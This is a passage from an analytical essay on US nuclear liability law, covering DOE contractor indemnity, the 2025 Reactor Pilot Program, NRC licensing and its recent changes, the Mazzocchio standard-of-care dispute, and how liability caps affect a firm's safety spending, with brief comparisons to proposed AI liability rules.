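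The government has paid out very little so far. Brown reports that payments totalled about $1.5 million by the time of the 1988 amendments, including $266,000 in settlements after a 1961 accident at SL-1, a small experimental reactor in Idaho. Congressional staff calculated that the total was about a thousandth of one per cent of the $124 billion the government had spent on these contracts over thirty years.

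The Department later paid about $78 million to settle a lawsuit over its plant at Fernald, Ohio, which had processed uranium for weapons. This was more than fifty times the total of all the earlier payments. There has not been a catastrophic accident, so these payments give little indication of what one would cost.

### Penalties for breaking safety rules

A contractor that pays no premium and faces no claims lacks two of the usual financial reasons to be careful. Members of Congress worried about this and considered several remedies, including excluding gross negligence and wilful misconduct from the indemnity. Under that exclusion, if a contractor's managers knew that a safety valve was broken and kept working anyway, the government could refuse to pay, and the victims might then have to collect from a bankrupt company. Congress rejected the exclusion in 1957 and again in 1988.

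Another remedy was subrogation, which would have let the government pay victims and then recover the money from the contractor. This would have protected the public as well as the indemnity does, while keeping the contractor financially liable. Congress rejected subrogation in 1988 and another attempt to make contractors accountable in 2005. Brown, writing for contractors, reports that before both votes they had said they would decline to work for the Department without protection from liability. He adds that the government would then have had to use its own employees or less competent companies with too few assets to pay claims.

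Congress chose penalties instead. Since 1988 the Department has been able to fine contractors, subcontractors and suppliers that break its nuclear safety rules. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges against a contractor's employees or directors who break those rules "knowingly and willfully". The managers in the example could therefore face prosecution even though the government would pay every claim against their company.

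Unlike a lawsuit for injuries, a penalty lets the Department of Energy act before anyone gets hurt. However, the fine depends on which rule the contractor broke, not on the damage that could follow. A violation that could lead to a $5 billion accident might bring a fine of only a few hundred thousand dollars.

Nonprofit contractors, including universities that manage national laboratories, face a lower cap on fines. Before 2005 the law exempted seven named organisations from these fines and automatically cancelled fines against nonprofit educational institutions. In 2005 Congress replaced both exceptions with a rule that fines against a nonprofit cannot exceed the fees it earned under the contract in the year of the violation. If a university earned $20 million for managing a laboratory that year, it could be fined up to $20 million, so it would not have to draw on its endowment.

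The Department's 2023 report claims that the indemnity "supports nuclear safety practices and outcomes". The penalties that Congress tied to the indemnity may well have this effect, but the indemnity itself removes a reason for caution. Whether the claim is true therefore depends on how strictly the Department enforces its rules. The Department has a reason to be lenient, because it hires the contractors and needs their work done on time.

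### Reactors that the Department has authorised since 2025

Until recently, this system mostly covered work the government had ordered for its own purposes. In May 2025 President Trump directed the Department to help private companies test new reactor designs without an NRC licence. The law exempts the Department and its contractors from the reactor licence that nearly everyone else needs. Two of the Department's research reactors, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and at the Idaho National Laboratory, have never had an NRC licence.

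The Department of Energy opened its Reactor Pilot Program in June 2025 and chose 11 projects by 10 companies in August. It aimed for at least three reactors to reach criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, by 4 July 2026. The Department announced criticality for Antares Nuclear on 4 June, Valar Atomics on 18 June and Aalo Atomics on 6 July. On 5 August an Oklo test reactor in Texas became the fifth to reach criticality under the Department's authorisation, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Oklo roundup*. A wider scheme has grown out of the pilot. *Nuclear Energy Launch Pad* (Tomer, 2026) describes it as open to projects on federal and private sites if the applicants bear all the costs.

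#### The safety review

The Department reviews these reactors under its own nuclear safety rules. World Nuclear News' *Licensing of Oklo pilot reactor facilities advances* reports that the first step for Oklo's Aurora plant in Idaho was a Nuclear Safety Design Agreement. The rules also require an analysis of what could go wrong and how the operator would prevent it, technical limits on how the reactor may run, and a quality assurance system.

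An NRC review is more open and more independent. The NRC holds public hearings and publishes its safety evaluations, and the law that created it in 1974 bars any other officer or agency from directing its work. Congress made the NRC a separate body because the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had both promoted reactors and judged their safety. In 1956, for example, the AEC's expert advisers warned that they lacked the information to be sure a planned reactor in Michigan would not endanger the public. As Ponangi and Lutz recount, the AEC kept the warning from Michigan's governor and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, then granted a conditional construction permit.

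The Department of Energy is in a similar position with the pilot reactors, because the President ordered it to approve at least three of them by a fixed date. That order gives the department less freedom to reject a reactor, though it doesn't show that any of its reviews was poor. Test reactors also tend to be smaller than commercial ones, so an accident would usually do less damage.

The Department's findings may also affect later NRC decisions. Another May 2025 order directed the NRC to speed up its review of designs the Department had already tested, and to look only at risks the Department had not addressed. Oklo plans to apply for an NRC licence before it runs its Idaho plant commercially.

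#### Whether the indemnity applies

The Department's page about the pilot does not mention an indemnity, but the law suggests that these companies receive one. The Act requires the Department to indemnify "any person who may conduct activities under a contract with the Department of Energy" if the work could make that person liable to the public. The companies need no NRC licence because the pilot relies, according to Power Magazine, on a section of the Atomic Energy Act that exempts reactors built under contract with the Department. It would be hard for the Department to argue that a company's contract counts for the licence exemption but not for the indemnity.

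A court might decide that the companies' agreements are not contracts under the indemnity section, because they are "other transaction" agreements, which federal law treats differently from ordinary purchasing contracts. That reading would also weaken the exemption from licensing, so the Department has little reason to adopt it. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, for which Ponangi and Lutz wrote, describes the agreements as contracts. Applicants must bear all the costs of their projects, but that rule does not settle whether they receive indemnity, since a company can pay to build and run its reactor while the government covers claims from the public.

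The indemnity therefore probably applies, although the wording of each agreement could matter. If it does, the government's exposure is far larger than it would be for a small reactor with an NRC licence. Liability is capped at about $16.6 billion for a reactor under contract with the Department, compared with $560 million for a licensed reactor below 100 megawatts. The licensed reactor's owner also buys insurance and pays a fee, while a company under contract would normally do neither. People living nearby could collect much more after a serious accident, but taxpayers would pay all of it, even though the company was testing a product it hoped to sell.

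## The licence as the condition of protection

Companies that do not work under a contract with the Department of Energy get the Act's protection through a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). To get the licence, an owner must satisfy the NRC that its reactor will be safe. The owner then keeps the protection even if it breaks the safety rules.

### How the Act ties protection to a licence

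The link works in four steps:

1. Nobody may possess or use a reactor without a licence, under a ban that appears in the U.S. Code's *Atomic Energy Licenses* (2015).
2. Section 170 of the Atomic Energy Act, as printed in the U.S. Code, makes financial protection a condition of every reactor licence. Financial protection means insurance or other proof that the owner can pay claims from the public.
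3. If the NRC requires less than $560 million of financial protection, it must agree to indemnify the licensee for claims above the required amount, up to a fixed limit.
4. The liability cap limits what all "persons indemnified" can owe together for one accident. The NRC's standard contract, in eCFR's *Form of indemnity agreement with licensees furnishing insurance policies* (2026), defines them as the licensee and anyone else who may be liable to the public.

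A company that ran a reactor without a licence would therefore break the law and have no cap on its liability. A licensee cannot opt out either, because letting its insurance lapse would breach a condition of its licence.

The standard contract also has terms for large reactors, though their federal indemnity has effectively ended. The contract still helps the public because it contains the waiver of defences for extraordinary nuclear occurrences.

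### What an applicant must show

To issue a licence, the NRC must find that the reactor "will provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The law largely leaves the NRC to decide how much safety is adequate, through its rules and its judgement of each application. The U.S. Code lets the NRC ask about an applicant's technical skill, finances and character. The applicant must also describe the reactor, swear that its statements are true, and propose technical limits on how the reactor will run. These limits become part of the licence, so an owner that exceeds them breaches it.

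The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts, reviews every application to build or operate a power reactor. Its reports are public unless they contain classified information.

The NRC can approve a plant in two stages, first granting a construction permit and then an operating licence once it finds that the company has built the plant as promised. Or the company can apply for a combined licence that covers both construction and operation. Before granting a combined licence, according to the U.S. Code, the NRC holds a public hearing, and it lists in the licence the tests that the finished plant must pass. For example, a cooling pump might have to deliver a certain flow of water, and the owner could not start the reactor until the NRC found that the pump had done so.

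People who might be affected by the plant can ask for another hearing before the plant starts operating. Under the U.S. Code, they have 60 days to ask, and their request must contain evidence that the plant will fail one of the tests and explain what danger would follow. This is a demanding standard for neighbours, who usually know much less about the plant than its owner does.

A licence lasts up to 40 years and the NRC can renew it. American plants are about 42 years old on average, so most were first reviewed decades ago. Much therefore depends on what the NRC checks after the licence is issued.

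### Checks on a running plant

The NRC usually has two resident inspectors at each plant, Nilsen (2026) reports for CNN in *Trump has undermined the agency*. Other inspectors visit through the year to check, for instance, that emergency valves close, water pumps work and the plant could withstand an earthquake. An NRC staff member told CNN that inspectors had found significant safety problems that the plants had missed.

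The NRC also rates each inspection finding by colour, from green for very low safety significance to red for high. It does more inspections at plants with worse records. If a problem is serious enough, the NRC can order changes, fine the owner or revoke the licence.

The NRC can revoke a licence on broad grounds, including a false statement in the application, a breach of the licence or of any NRC regulation, and the discovery of a problem that would have led it to refuse the licence. Since 1980, the year after Three Mile Island, every reactor licence has required the owner to notify the NRC immediately of any accident that could release too much radioactive material. Once it revokes a licence, the NRC can take back the nuclear fuel. In cases of extreme importance to public safety, the U.S. Code allows the NRC to enter and run the plant before the revocation procedure is complete.

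Losing its licence would cost an owner far more than most fines, because the plant could no longer sell electricity, but it would not end the liability protection. Under the standard contract, the owner must keep its insurance, and the government's promise continues, until all the radioactive material has left the site or the NRC allows a change. This is sensible, because fuel remains dangerous after a reactor stops. Owners therefore fear revocation because they would lose income, not because they would lose protection. The government could not threaten AI developers in the same way, because they need no federal licence to train a model.

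### Four possible conditions

A legislature that wants to reward safety with liability protection could make that protection depend on whether a company holds a licence, was following the rules when an accident happened, has a good safety rating, or pays a price that reflects its risk.

Suppose a reactor has a valid licence and gets the best possible rating in January. In March its managers learn that a backup cooling pump has failed. The licence requires a working backup, but they keep the reactor running. In October the main pump fails too, and the accident causes $5 billion in claims. The table shows how the owner would fare under each condition.

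| Condition | Does the owner have protection in October? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a licence | Yes | The owner keeps its protection while ignoring the broken pump |
| Following the rules on the day of the accident | No | Victims could lose their compensation too, unless the law protects it separately |
| Having a good safety rating | Yes, unless inspectors have found the fault and lowered the rating | The rating can be months out of date |
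| Paying a price that reflects risk | Yes, if it has paid | The price is too low if nobody outside the plant knows about the pump |

Protection under the Act depends only on holding a licence. Section 170 does not make the liability cap or the indemnity depend on whether the owner follows safety rules or how the NRC rates the plant. The NRC can fine the owner or shut down the plant after a bad inspection, but the cap stays the same.

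In the secondary layer, too, every owner faces the same maximum retrospective premium per reactor, regardless of risk. Before 1988 the NRC could set a lower premium for a reactor because of its size, its location or other factors related to the hazard. Congress removed that power when it raised the maximum from $5 million to $63 million. The NRC can still reduce an owner's annual payment to avoid financial hardship, but the owner has to pay the difference later with interest.

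Charging plants according to their risk would have been more useful after the maximum payment rose in 1988. A 20% discount would have saved the safest plants at most $1 million per reactor under the old maximum and $12.6 million under the new one. The incentive would still have been weak, because owners pay only after a large accident, which they may never expect. A discount on a yearly payment would probably affect their decisions more.

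### When the owner breaks the rules

A breach of the safety rules does not void the government's indemnity. Under the standard contract, the NRC's obligations "shall not be affected by any failure on the part of the licensee" to do what the contract requires. The licensee's bankruptcy does not release the NRC either.

Read strictly, that clause covers only duties under the contract, such as keeping insurance and paying fees. The contract does not require the owner to follow safety rules, and neither the contract nor section 170 lets the NRC withdraw the indemnity from an owner that breaks them. The liability cap has no exception for such owners either. The first $500 million of coverage for a large reactor comes from a commercial insurance policy, which is a separate contract with its own terms.

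A deliberate breach does not change the cap or the indemnity. Congress barred anyone who intentionally and wrongfully causes a nuclear accident from using the waiver of defences to collect for their own injuries, but it wrote no similar exception into the cap for an owner whose managers knew about a broken pump.

#### Why victims should be paid anyway

Suppose the fireworks company has a permit to store 10 tonnes of stock, but secretly stores 20. The warehouse explodes and does $5 million of damage, the limit of the company's insurance. If the breach voided the policy, the neighbours would have to collect from a company that may now be bankrupt. They would suffer most of the punishment for the breach, although they could not have known about the extra stock.

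Reactor accidents raise the same problem on a larger scale. Serious accidents are more likely at plants that have neglected safety, so cover that depended on compliance would often fail when people needed it. Whoever had to pay would also have a reason to look for a breach, and might well find one because a reactor must meet so many requirements. Families could then wait years while lawyers argued over whether the breach mattered. Suppliers and lenders, who share the owner's protection, would lose it over decisions they did not make.

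These are strong reasons to pay the victims, but they do not justify limiting what a reckless owner must pay. In the example of the two pumps, the owner would owe the same amount per reactor as companies that had done nothing wrong. The law could have the common fund pay victims and then require the owner to repay, say, another $1 billion from its own assets. Victims would receive just as much, and managers would have more reason to repair the pump.

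The Act already allows something similar when an owner fails to pay its retrospective premium. The NRC can pay the premium and then recover the money, with a legal claim on all the owner's property as security. If the owner can afford to repay but does not do so within 120 days, the NRC will move to suspend its licence for 30 days and can then terminate it. Congress could extend this method from unpaid premiums to serious breaches of safety rules.

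Recovering the money would be harder after a severe accident, because the owner might have little left except a wrecked plant, so the threat would work best against utilities with several plants and other valuable assets. The threat would also make reactors more expensive to finance, since lenders would worry about a bill far above the normal premium. Congress accepted a similar argument when it refused to let the Department of Energy recover money from its contractors. The argument is weaker for a penalty limited to managers who knowingly break the rules, because an honest company can avoid that risk.

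### A licensed site with no protection

A licence does not always bring protection. Companies that store spent fuel away from a reactor have neither an indemnity nor a cap on liability, because both depend on the NRC requiring financial protection. Under section 170, a reactor licence "shall" include that requirement, but a licence for nuclear materials "may" include it, and the NRC has not imposed it on these storage sites.

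Having no cap on liability helps the neighbours only if the company can pay. Suppose a storage company has $40 million in insurance and assets, and an accident does $300 million of damage. The neighbours could win judgments for the full amount and still collect only $40 million. If the NRC had required the company to carry $100 million of insurance, the Act would have provided up to $460 million of federal indemnity above it. The neighbours would then receive the full $300 million, including $200 million from taxpayers.

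In a $1 billion accident, the cap would limit claimants to $560 million, which is still fourteen times what they could collect from the company today. The main argument against extending the protection is the cost to taxpayers, who would back a private business that pays only a small fee. Section 170 appears to let the NRC extend it without a new law.

### When the regulator is too lenient

Every large reactor has the same liability cap, so if the NRC licensed one carelessly, other reactor owners and the victims would bear much of the cost of a severe accident there.

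The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) promoted and licensed reactors and, from 1957, also indemnified their owners. The indemnity might have made the AEC more cautious, but the Treasury would have paid, and refusing a licence meant holding back the industry the AEC was supposed to build.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 included one safeguard of its own, a requirement that the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards review every power reactor application and publish its findings. The year before, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had concealed its advisers' warning about the Michigan plant. Even so, Congress let the AEC keep both promoting and regulating nuclear power until 1974.

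#### The changes since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations and decide on applications faster, within 18 months for new reactors and 12 months for the continued operation of existing ones. According to POWER's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026), the order also tells the NRC to consider economic and national security benefits alongside safety, and aims to quadruple US nuclear capacity by 2050. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the order as directing the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power, which was part of the AEC's job.

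The NRC has since changed much of its licensing system:

- In February 2026 it announced that it would combine its licensing and inspection teams. POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026) adds that the order enforces its deadlines by limiting the fees the NRC can recover.
- In July it proposed a 553-page set of licensing rules, which Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, calls possibly its most consequential licensing reform in a generation.
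- On 3 November it published deadlines for contested hearings, usually 18 months for the most complex cases. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes that the NRC dropped a plan to limit representation by people who are not lawyers, which could have made it harder for local groups to take part.
- The same month it narrowed the role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026). The law still requires the committee to review each new power reactor, but it sees licence amendments only when the NRC refers them.

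Supporters of these changes reasonably complain about delay. The order notes that the government authorised 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978, and that only two new ones have entered commercial operation since. At the signing, the head of Constellation, the largest operator of US nuclear plants, said the industry was "answering silly questions, not the important ones", according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*. The NRC could speed up its reviews without weakening them if it dropped questions that have little to do with safety.

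Congress had already told the NRC in 2024 to decide on some combined licences within 25 months, but only for designs that the NRC has approved, or very similar ones, at or beside the site of an existing plant. The 2025 order sets a shorter deadline and also covers unfamiliar designs.

The NRC also has fewer people to do the work. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost "the very senior, most experienced folks" and would replace them with interns and fellows. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time jobs. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports these staffing problems and describes a new rule that lets applicants reuse test data from reactors built under the Departments of Energy and Defense. Critics such as the Union of Concerned Scientists feared that the rule would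 bypass independent review. The NRC replied that applicants must still meet all its requirements and that the rule does not let the agency skip its own evaluation.

Inspections may also become less frequent. An internal document that CNN saw in March 2026 proposed cutting annual inspection hours by 40%, although officials said the resident inspectors would stay. Allison Macfarlane, a former head of the NRC, compared the risk with Japan before Fukushima, where a regulator too close to the industry had allowed self-inspections that missed safety problems. The cut matters more if licensing also becomes less thorough, because inspectors are the most likely to find what a hurried review missed.

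The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, denies that the agency has lost its autonomy. He argues that growing demand for power requires regulators to license reactors more quickly (Acharya, 2026, *'Independence does not mean isolation'*). That may be true, but demand for electricity does not make a reactor safer, and the AEC showed how easily a regulator can confuse meeting demand with ensuring safety.

The NRC is probably more likely to make lenient decisions now than before 2025, mainly because it must judge unfamiliar designs quickly while losing experienced staff. This does not show that it has approved an unsafe reactor. The NRC could also meet its deadlines by refusing applications, so whether it refuses weak ones will be a better test of its independence than how quickly it decides.

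## Whether following federal rules protects an operator in court

A reactor's owner keeps its liability cap even if it breaks the safety rules, and in some states it may owe its neighbours nothing if it follows them. In Illinois, someone who falls ill after a release of radiation must show that the release exceeded federal limits, while a claimant in Iowa can win without showing that.

### A cap and a complete defence

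Suppose the fireworks company has a permit to store 10 tonnes of stock and stays within that limit, but its warehouse explodes and does $10 million of damage. Under a $6 million liability cap, the neighbours would still receive $6 million, but they would receive nothing if obeying the permit were a complete defence. Lawyers call such a defence a safe harbour, and some bills would offer one to AI developers.

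A defence based on compliance with federal rules could defeat a claim of any size, whereas the liability cap for a large reactor matters only if a disaster leads to more than $16.3 billion in claims. The defence might not work after an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, when the operator waives any issue of fault. It could also help companies that have no cap, such as those that store spent fuel away from a reactor. In Illinois, such a company could probably defeat a claim by showing it had kept to the federal limits.

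### The Silkwood case

The courts disagree about the standard of care, the level of caution a defendant must have shown to avoid liability. NRC rules limit how much radiation a licensee may release and how large a dose the public may receive. A court could treat those limits as the whole standard, or as a minimum that a careful company should sometimes improve on.

Both sides cite the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp.* (1984) more than any other. Karen Silkwood was a laboratory analyst at an Oklahoma plant that made plutonium fuel. In November 1974, monitors detected plutonium on her three days in a row, and then in her apartment. She died in an unrelated car accident a week later. Her father sued under Oklahoma law, and a jury awarded $505,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages.

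Kerr-McGee, which owned the plant, argued that punitive damages would let a state regulate nuclear safety, which only the federal government may do. The Court disagreed, five to four. It admitted that exclusive federal regulation and state damages awards were in tension, but found that "Congress intended to stand by both concepts". Federal law would override an award only if federal and state standards conflicted irreconcilably or the award frustrated federal aims. In dissent, Justice Blackmun objected that Congress had kept states out of nuclear safety because they lacked the expertise, yet the Court was letting juries punish companies for procedures the jurors thought inadequate.

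The case did not settle whether a company that obeys every rule can still be liable, because the evidence on compliance was mixed. The plant could not account for 0.522% of its plutonium, slightly above the 0.5% that the NRC allowed. But the NRC's investigation of Silkwood's contamination found only one violation, a failure to record the dates of two urine samples.

### The 1988 provision and the Missouri lawsuit

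In 1988 Congress created a federal claim, the public liability action, for anyone who sues over a nuclear incident. Courts decide it under rules that "shall be derived from the law of the State" where the incident occurs, "unless such law is inconsistent with the provisions of such section". The section in question, section 170 of the Atomic Energy Act, contains the liability cap and the indemnity but no radiation limits. Those limits are in the NRC's regulations, so Congress left courts to decide whether a claimant must prove a breach of them.

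Two sisters, Nikki Mazzocchio and Angela Kraus, brought the case that divided the appeals courts. During the Second World War, Mallinckrodt processed uranium for the government in St. Louis. Some of the radioactive waste ended up at a site beside Coldwater Creek, in a suburb where the sisters later lived. Cotter Corporation bought the waste in the late 1960s under a federal licence. It shipped some to Colorado, mixed the rest with soil and dumped the mixture in a landfill. Cotter later certified that the creek site was clean, but surveys found it was not.

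Water from the creek used to flood the sisters' apartments. In 2018 doctors diagnosed both women with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The sisters sued in 2022, alleging that Cotter and others had broken federal and Missouri rules. They also argued that the defendants were strictly liable. These claims have not yet gone to trial.

Cotter asked for dismissal, arguing that the sisters had not properly alleged a breach of federal limits. In *Mazzocchio et al v. Cotter Corporation et al* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri refused and rejected the idea that every such lawsuit must rest on a breach of federal regulations. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Missouri, upheld that ruling on 30 October 2024.

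### The argument for federal limits only

The federal government sets out this position most fully in the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (2026), which it filed when the case reached the Supreme Court:

1. Only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety, apart from powers that Congress has expressly given to the states.
2. A standard of care for radioactive material is a safety rule. If a jury makes a company pay for a release within the federal limit, it has in effect set a lower limit.
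3. Since 1988 these lawsuits have arisen under federal law, which borrows state law only to fill gaps. Congress took this approach from a statute on offshore oil and gas platforms, under which courts use state law only where federal law does not address the issue.
4. NRC regulations already address how much radiation a company may release, so there is no gap to fill.

A claimant must therefore prove a breach of the federal limits. State law would still decide other matters, such as how to prove that the release caused the illness and how long the claimant has to sue.

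Several appeals courts reached the same result with less attention to the wording of the 1988 provision. They worried that juries would reset safety levels one case at a time. According to *Mazzocchio v. Cotter Corp., Brooding Federal Interests, and Problems of Preemption*, a comment in the *Columbia Law Review*, the Third Circuit raised this concern in the Three Mile Island litigation in 1995, and the Seventh Circuit called adherence to federal standards "a necessity" in 1994.

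### The argument for state standards

Judge Arnold (2024), in *Nikki Mazzocchio v. Cotter Corporation*, gave the Eighth Circuit's reasons for disagreeing:

1. Under the 1988 provision, state law supplies the rules of decision unless it is inconsistent with section 170.
2. A standard of care is one of those rules.
3. Section 170 does not mention federal radiation limits, so a stricter state standard is not inconsistent with it.
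4. The Supreme Court had already held in Silkwood that Congress accepted the influence of state damages awards on nuclear safety. Congress limited punitive damages in 1988 but left the rest of that decision alone.

States still cannot write their own radiation rules for reactors, but juries can decide after an injury whether a company was careful enough, as they do for cars and medical devices. The *Columbia Law Review* comment supports the ruling but concedes that jurors know much more about cars than about radioactive waste.

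Arnold also pointed out that the NRC had described compliance with its rules as evidence of reasonable care but not conclusive proof. That statement is weaker support than it seems, because the NRC made it in 1986, two years before Congress created the federal claim.

The Department of Justice disputes the second premise, arguing that "rules for decision" could mean only the general framework of a claim, such as duty, breach and causation, and that rules "derived from" state law need not copy it exactly. The sisters' lawyers, Keane, Kirksey and colleagues, reply in *Supplemental Brief for Respondents* (2026) that a state can hardly define duty and breach without saying how much care a company owes. They add that the NRC bases its limits on research and testimony, so those limits are not "derived from" Missouri law.

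The wording favours the sisters, because Congress could easily have named the NRC's regulations alongside section 170 but did not. The government's better argument is that it would be odd for Congress to move these lawsuits into federal law and at the same time weaken the federal check on them. Under the Silkwood test, a court could refuse to apply a state standard that frustrated federal aims. On the Eighth Circuit's reading, a court must apply even a very strict state standard unless it conflicts with section 170 itself.

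### The Supreme Court's refusal

The Department of Justice called the Eighth Circuit's ruling wrong, but its brief of 9 April 2026 advised the Supreme Court not to review it yet. The sisters also allege breaches of federal limits, so the choice of standard might not change the result. Missouri courts treat federal regulations as evidence of proper care, which could make the two standards similar in practice. Only Cotter and its former parent, Commonwealth Edison, asked for review, so the Court could not decide what standard applies to defendants without a federal licence.

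Cotter Corporation's *Supplemental Brief for Petitioners* (2026) answers that the difference is already clear, because the federal limits would not matter under strict liability. It also warns that companies may have to settle before they get another chance at review, and that the operators of the seven reactors in the Eighth Circuit's states now face years of uncertainty. The sisters' lawyers reply that the government would not have advised waiting if the ruling seriously threatened its plans to expand nuclear power. That is a fair point, though the government may prefer to argue the question in a case with a final judgment.

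On 18 May 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal and, as is usual, gave no reasons, according to Nuclear News' *Supreme Court declines to hear case involving St. Louis contamination* (2026). The refusal leaves the Eighth Circuit's ruling in force in that circuit and lets the sisters' lawsuit continue, but it does not endorse either position.

### How many courts are on each side

The parties and commentators count the appeals courts differently:

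| Who is counting | Courts for federal limits only | Courts for state standards |
|---|---|---|
| Cotter, and the *Columbia Law Review* comment | five: Third, Sixth, Seventh, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits | one: Eighth |
| Department of Justice | three: Third, Seventh and Eleventh | one: Eighth |
| The sisters' lawyers | one | one: Eighth |

Arnold & Porter's *Eighth Circuit Creates Circuit Split Under Price-Anderson Act* (2024) also counts five, as does the firm's later article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Leaves Door Open to State-Law-Based Tort Liability for Nuclear Licensees* (2026) follows the government's count of three.

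The counts of five and three circuits differ over whether to include the Sixth and Ninth. According to the Department of Justice, the Sixth Circuit's 1997 case was about a deadline for suing, and the Ninth Circuit discussed the standard of care in 2008 without needing to decide it. Cotter replies that the Sixth Circuit said in 2002 that it had joined the other courts in treating NRC regulations as conclusive.

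The safest count is that three courts have squarely decided that federal regulations determine the duty of care. The Sixth and Ninth Circuits have endorsed that answer, so an operator in either circuit would still have good reason to expect it. The sisters' count of one is hard to accept, because the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits both stated the rule plainly.

The Tenth Circuit leans the other way. In 2015 Judge Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote for the court that state law normally applies unless it conflicts with section 170. But the defendants had given up most of their arguments on the point, so the ruling carries less weight. Morgan Lewis' *Tenth Circuit Finds Price-Anderson Act Does Not Preempt Nuisance Claims* explains that the court let neighbours bring a state nuisance claim even if they could not prove a "nuclear incident" as the Act defines it.

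The law firm Pillsbury lists seven circuits, including the Second and Fifth, that read the Act as broadly displacing state tort claims. Being on that list doesn't mean a circuit uses federal rules as the standard of care, because a court can require claimants to use the federal claim and still let state law supply that standard, as the Eighth Circuit did.

### A release within the limit

Suppose the federal limit is 100 units of radiation a year and a plant releases 80. A $1 million filter would cut the release to 20. Without the filter, one neighbour will develop cancer over the life of the plant and suffer $3 million in losses. Assume the neighbour can prove the radiation caused the cancer, which would be very difficult in practice.

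| Rule | What else the neighbour must prove | What the neighbour receives |
|---|---|---|
| Federal limits only | The release was above 100 units | Nothing |
| State negligence rule | A careful operator would have fitted the filter | $3 million if the jury agrees, otherwise nothing |
| State strict liability rule | Nothing | $3 million |

If only the federal limits count, the operator saves $1 million by leaving out the filter, and the neighbour bears the $3 million loss. The operator has a strong reason to stay below 100 units, but the threat of lawsuits gives it no reason to go from 80 to 20. Many neighbours would also lose the benefit of the strict liability rules that almost all states have adopted.

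Under strict liability, the operator would fit the filter because it would cost $1 million, against $3 million in damages. Under a negligence rule it would probably do the same, because a jury could see that a cheap filter would have prevented a serious illness. The operator could tell the jury that it had obeyed the federal limit, but that would not decide the case. Its insurer would pay the first claims under either rule, so the operator's financial incentive would come mostly from its premiums.

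The case for relying on federal limits is stronger if the filter costs $5 million. Spending that much to prevent $3 million in losses would be wasteful, and a well-informed jury would not call the operator negligent. But jurors who know that a neighbour has cancer may decide in hindsight that any filter was worth buying. An operator that fears such verdicts might fit the filter anyway, or decide not to build the plant. Strict liability avoids this problem, because the operator can leave out the filter and pay the neighbour $3 million.

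There is some sign that state liability encourages operators to do more than the minimum. After the Supreme Court's refusal, the National Law Review article advised licensees to review whether their practices exceed federal minimums where they are most exposed to lawsuits. This is only lawyers' advice, and no one has yet shown that operators have followed it.

Relying on federal limits alone also means the neighbour depends on the NRC to set them correctly. If the NRC sets the limit at 100 units when 80 can cause cancer, no jury can correct the mistake. This risk is greater if the NRC has become more lenient since 2025.

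However, the federal rules also require licensees to keep radiation "as low as is reasonably achievable", even below the numerical limits. The trial judge in the Silkwood case held that a company cannot prove it has met this duty just by keeping releases under a fixed number. If courts made the duty part of the federal standard of care, the neighbour could argue that a $1 million filter was reasonably achievable. A jury would then weigh the cost of the filter against the harm, much as it would under a negligence rule, and the operator would lose much of the certainty of a fixed limit.

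## Whether a liability cap weakens the incentive to be safe

A liability cap makes a company less careful only if the company could have paid more than the cap. For American reactor owners, the cap of about $16.3 billion probably matters less than the rule that all owners share the cost of a large accident. An owner whose reactor fails owes at most about $166 million in retrospective premiums, far less than it would lose at its own site.

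### How much care a company will buy

Economists usually assume that a company chooses the safety spending that makes its own total costs smallest. If it spends x a year on care, the chance of an accident is p(x), which falls as x rises. Its yearly cost is then:

x + p(x) × (the smallest of the harm, its assets and the cap)

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) works out this model for a company whose assets are smaller than the harm it might cause. A liability cap enters the formula the same way a shortage of assets does. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x) × the full harm, where x is spending on care and p(x) is the probability of an accident. At that level, one more dollar of care would reduce average harm by one dollar.

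Suppose an explosion at the fireworks warehouse would do $10 million of damage, and the company is strictly liable. It can hire a watchman for $10,000 a year, add sprinklers for another $40,000, and then split its stock between separate sheds for another $80,000. The table shows how the company's total yearly cost varies with the amount it would have to pay after an explosion.

| Safety measures | Spending | Chance of explosion | Cost if it would pay $2 million | Cost if it would pay $6 million | Cost if it would pay $10 million |
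|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 4% | $80,000 | $240,000 | $400,000 |
| Watchman | $10,000 | 3% | $70,000 (lowest) | $190,000 | $310,000 |
| Watchman and sprinklers | $50,000 | 2% | $90,000 | $170,000 (lowest) | $250,000 |
| All three | $130,000 | 1% | $150,000 | $190,000 | $230,000 (lowest) |

If the company has $2 million in assets and the cap is $6 million, it hires the watchman and takes no further precautions. It would do the same without the cap, because it could never pay more than $2 million.

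If the company has $12 million in assets, the cap matters. Without one, the company would owe the full $10 million and would take all three measures. With a $6 million cap, it leaves out the separate sheds, which raises the chance of an explosion from 1% to 2%. The company spends $80,000 a year less on safety, while average damage rises by $100,000.

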